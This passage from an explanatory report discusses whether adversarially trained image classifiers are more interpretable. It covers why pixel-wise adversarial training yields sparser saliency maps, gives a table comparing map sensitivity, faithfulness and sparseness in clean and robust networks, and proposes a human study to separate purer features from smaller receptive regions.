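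A natural-looking picture can also come from a unit that stands for more than one cause. The search climbs towards one peak in the unit's response, so if a unit responded to both cars and dogs, a search that started near the "car" peak could produce a perfect car and no sign of a dog. A picture of a car on a road may come from a unit that has merged cars and roads.

Other results on robust networks also do not measure whether a person can tell what a feature represents. These results are the networks' lower SAE errors and, in one language model, smaller circuits at high faithfulness.

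### Saliency maps of robust networks

A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel of one image influences the network's answer. The simplest version uses the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. Studies since 2019 have found that these maps are sparser and look more like the object in robust networks than in clean-trained ones.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace the sparsity to the type of attack used in training. A linear classifier ⟨w, x⟩ + b shows why, since its gradient is simply w. An attack that may change every pixel by up to ε can change the output by at most

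ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = ε‖w‖₁

Training against this pixel-wise attack therefore penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and the lasso produces zeros with the same kind of penalty. An attack whose change has Euclidean length at most ε can change the output by at most ε‖w‖₂, so training against it does not favour zeros. For example, the gradients (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have length 5, so they are equally vulnerable to the Euclidean attack. With ε = 0.1, the pixel-wise attack can change the output by 0.5 for the first gradient and 0.7 for the second, so training against it favours the gradient with a zero.

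Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks trained with an objective closely related to adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attack shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. Among such classifiers, it has the lowest sum of the gradient's average L1 norm and a measure of complexity.

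Experiments on deeper networks agree with the theory. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, pixel-wise adversarial training made the gradients sparser and lowered their L1 norm. On CIFAR-10 this happened even when the attacks were weak enough to leave accuracy on unaltered images about the same as after clean training. Training against attacks of limited total size did not increase the Hoyer score of the gradients.

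The last result matters for feature purification because Allen-Zhu and Li used attacks of limited total size when they measured how much the weights change, and they interpreted that change as purification. If both findings hold, features can become purer without saliency maps becoming sparser. Saliency maps can also become sparser without purer features, because the L1 penalty acts on pixels rather than on the causes M. A cause that covers the whole image needs a dense gradient, so the penalty would work against representing it faithfully.

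Sparse maps are not always accurate explanations either. In *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022) trained two image classifiers on ten ImageNet classes, using pixel-wise attacks for the robust versions. They made maps with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and scored them on sensitivity and faithfulness. Sensitivity measures how much a map changes when the image changes slightly (lower is better). Faithfulness measures whether removing the pixels marked as important affects the prediction as expected from the map (higher is better).

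| Network | Training | Maximum sensitivity | Faithfulness estimate | Sparseness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10 | Clean | 0.0233 | −0.22 | 0.59 | 97% |
| PreResNet10 | Adversarial | 0.0001 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 79% |
| VGG19 | Clean | 0.635 | −0.176 | 0.638 | 96% |
| VGG19 | Adversarial | 0.060 | −0.222 | 0.694 | 94% |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and more stable in both networks. It made them much more faithful to the network's behaviour in PreResNet10 but slightly less faithful in VGG19. Moshe and colleagues conclude that robust models are more interpretable in general, but the VGG19 result supports this only in part. Someone who saw only the VGG19 maps could easily trust the sparser ones more, even though they were slightly less faithful.

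Pixel-wise training might still help people understand features by making them respond to smaller parts of an image. This property best predicted interpretability in the study by Colin and colleagues, but that study included no adversarially trained networks. Researchers could test the idea by giving participants the study's two tasks for three versions of one architecture: one trained on clean images, one trained against pixel-wise attacks, and one trained against attacks of limited total size. If both robust versions were easier to interpret than the clean one, purer features would be a plausible reason. If only the pixel-wise version were easier to interpret, the more likely reason would be that its features cover less of the image.
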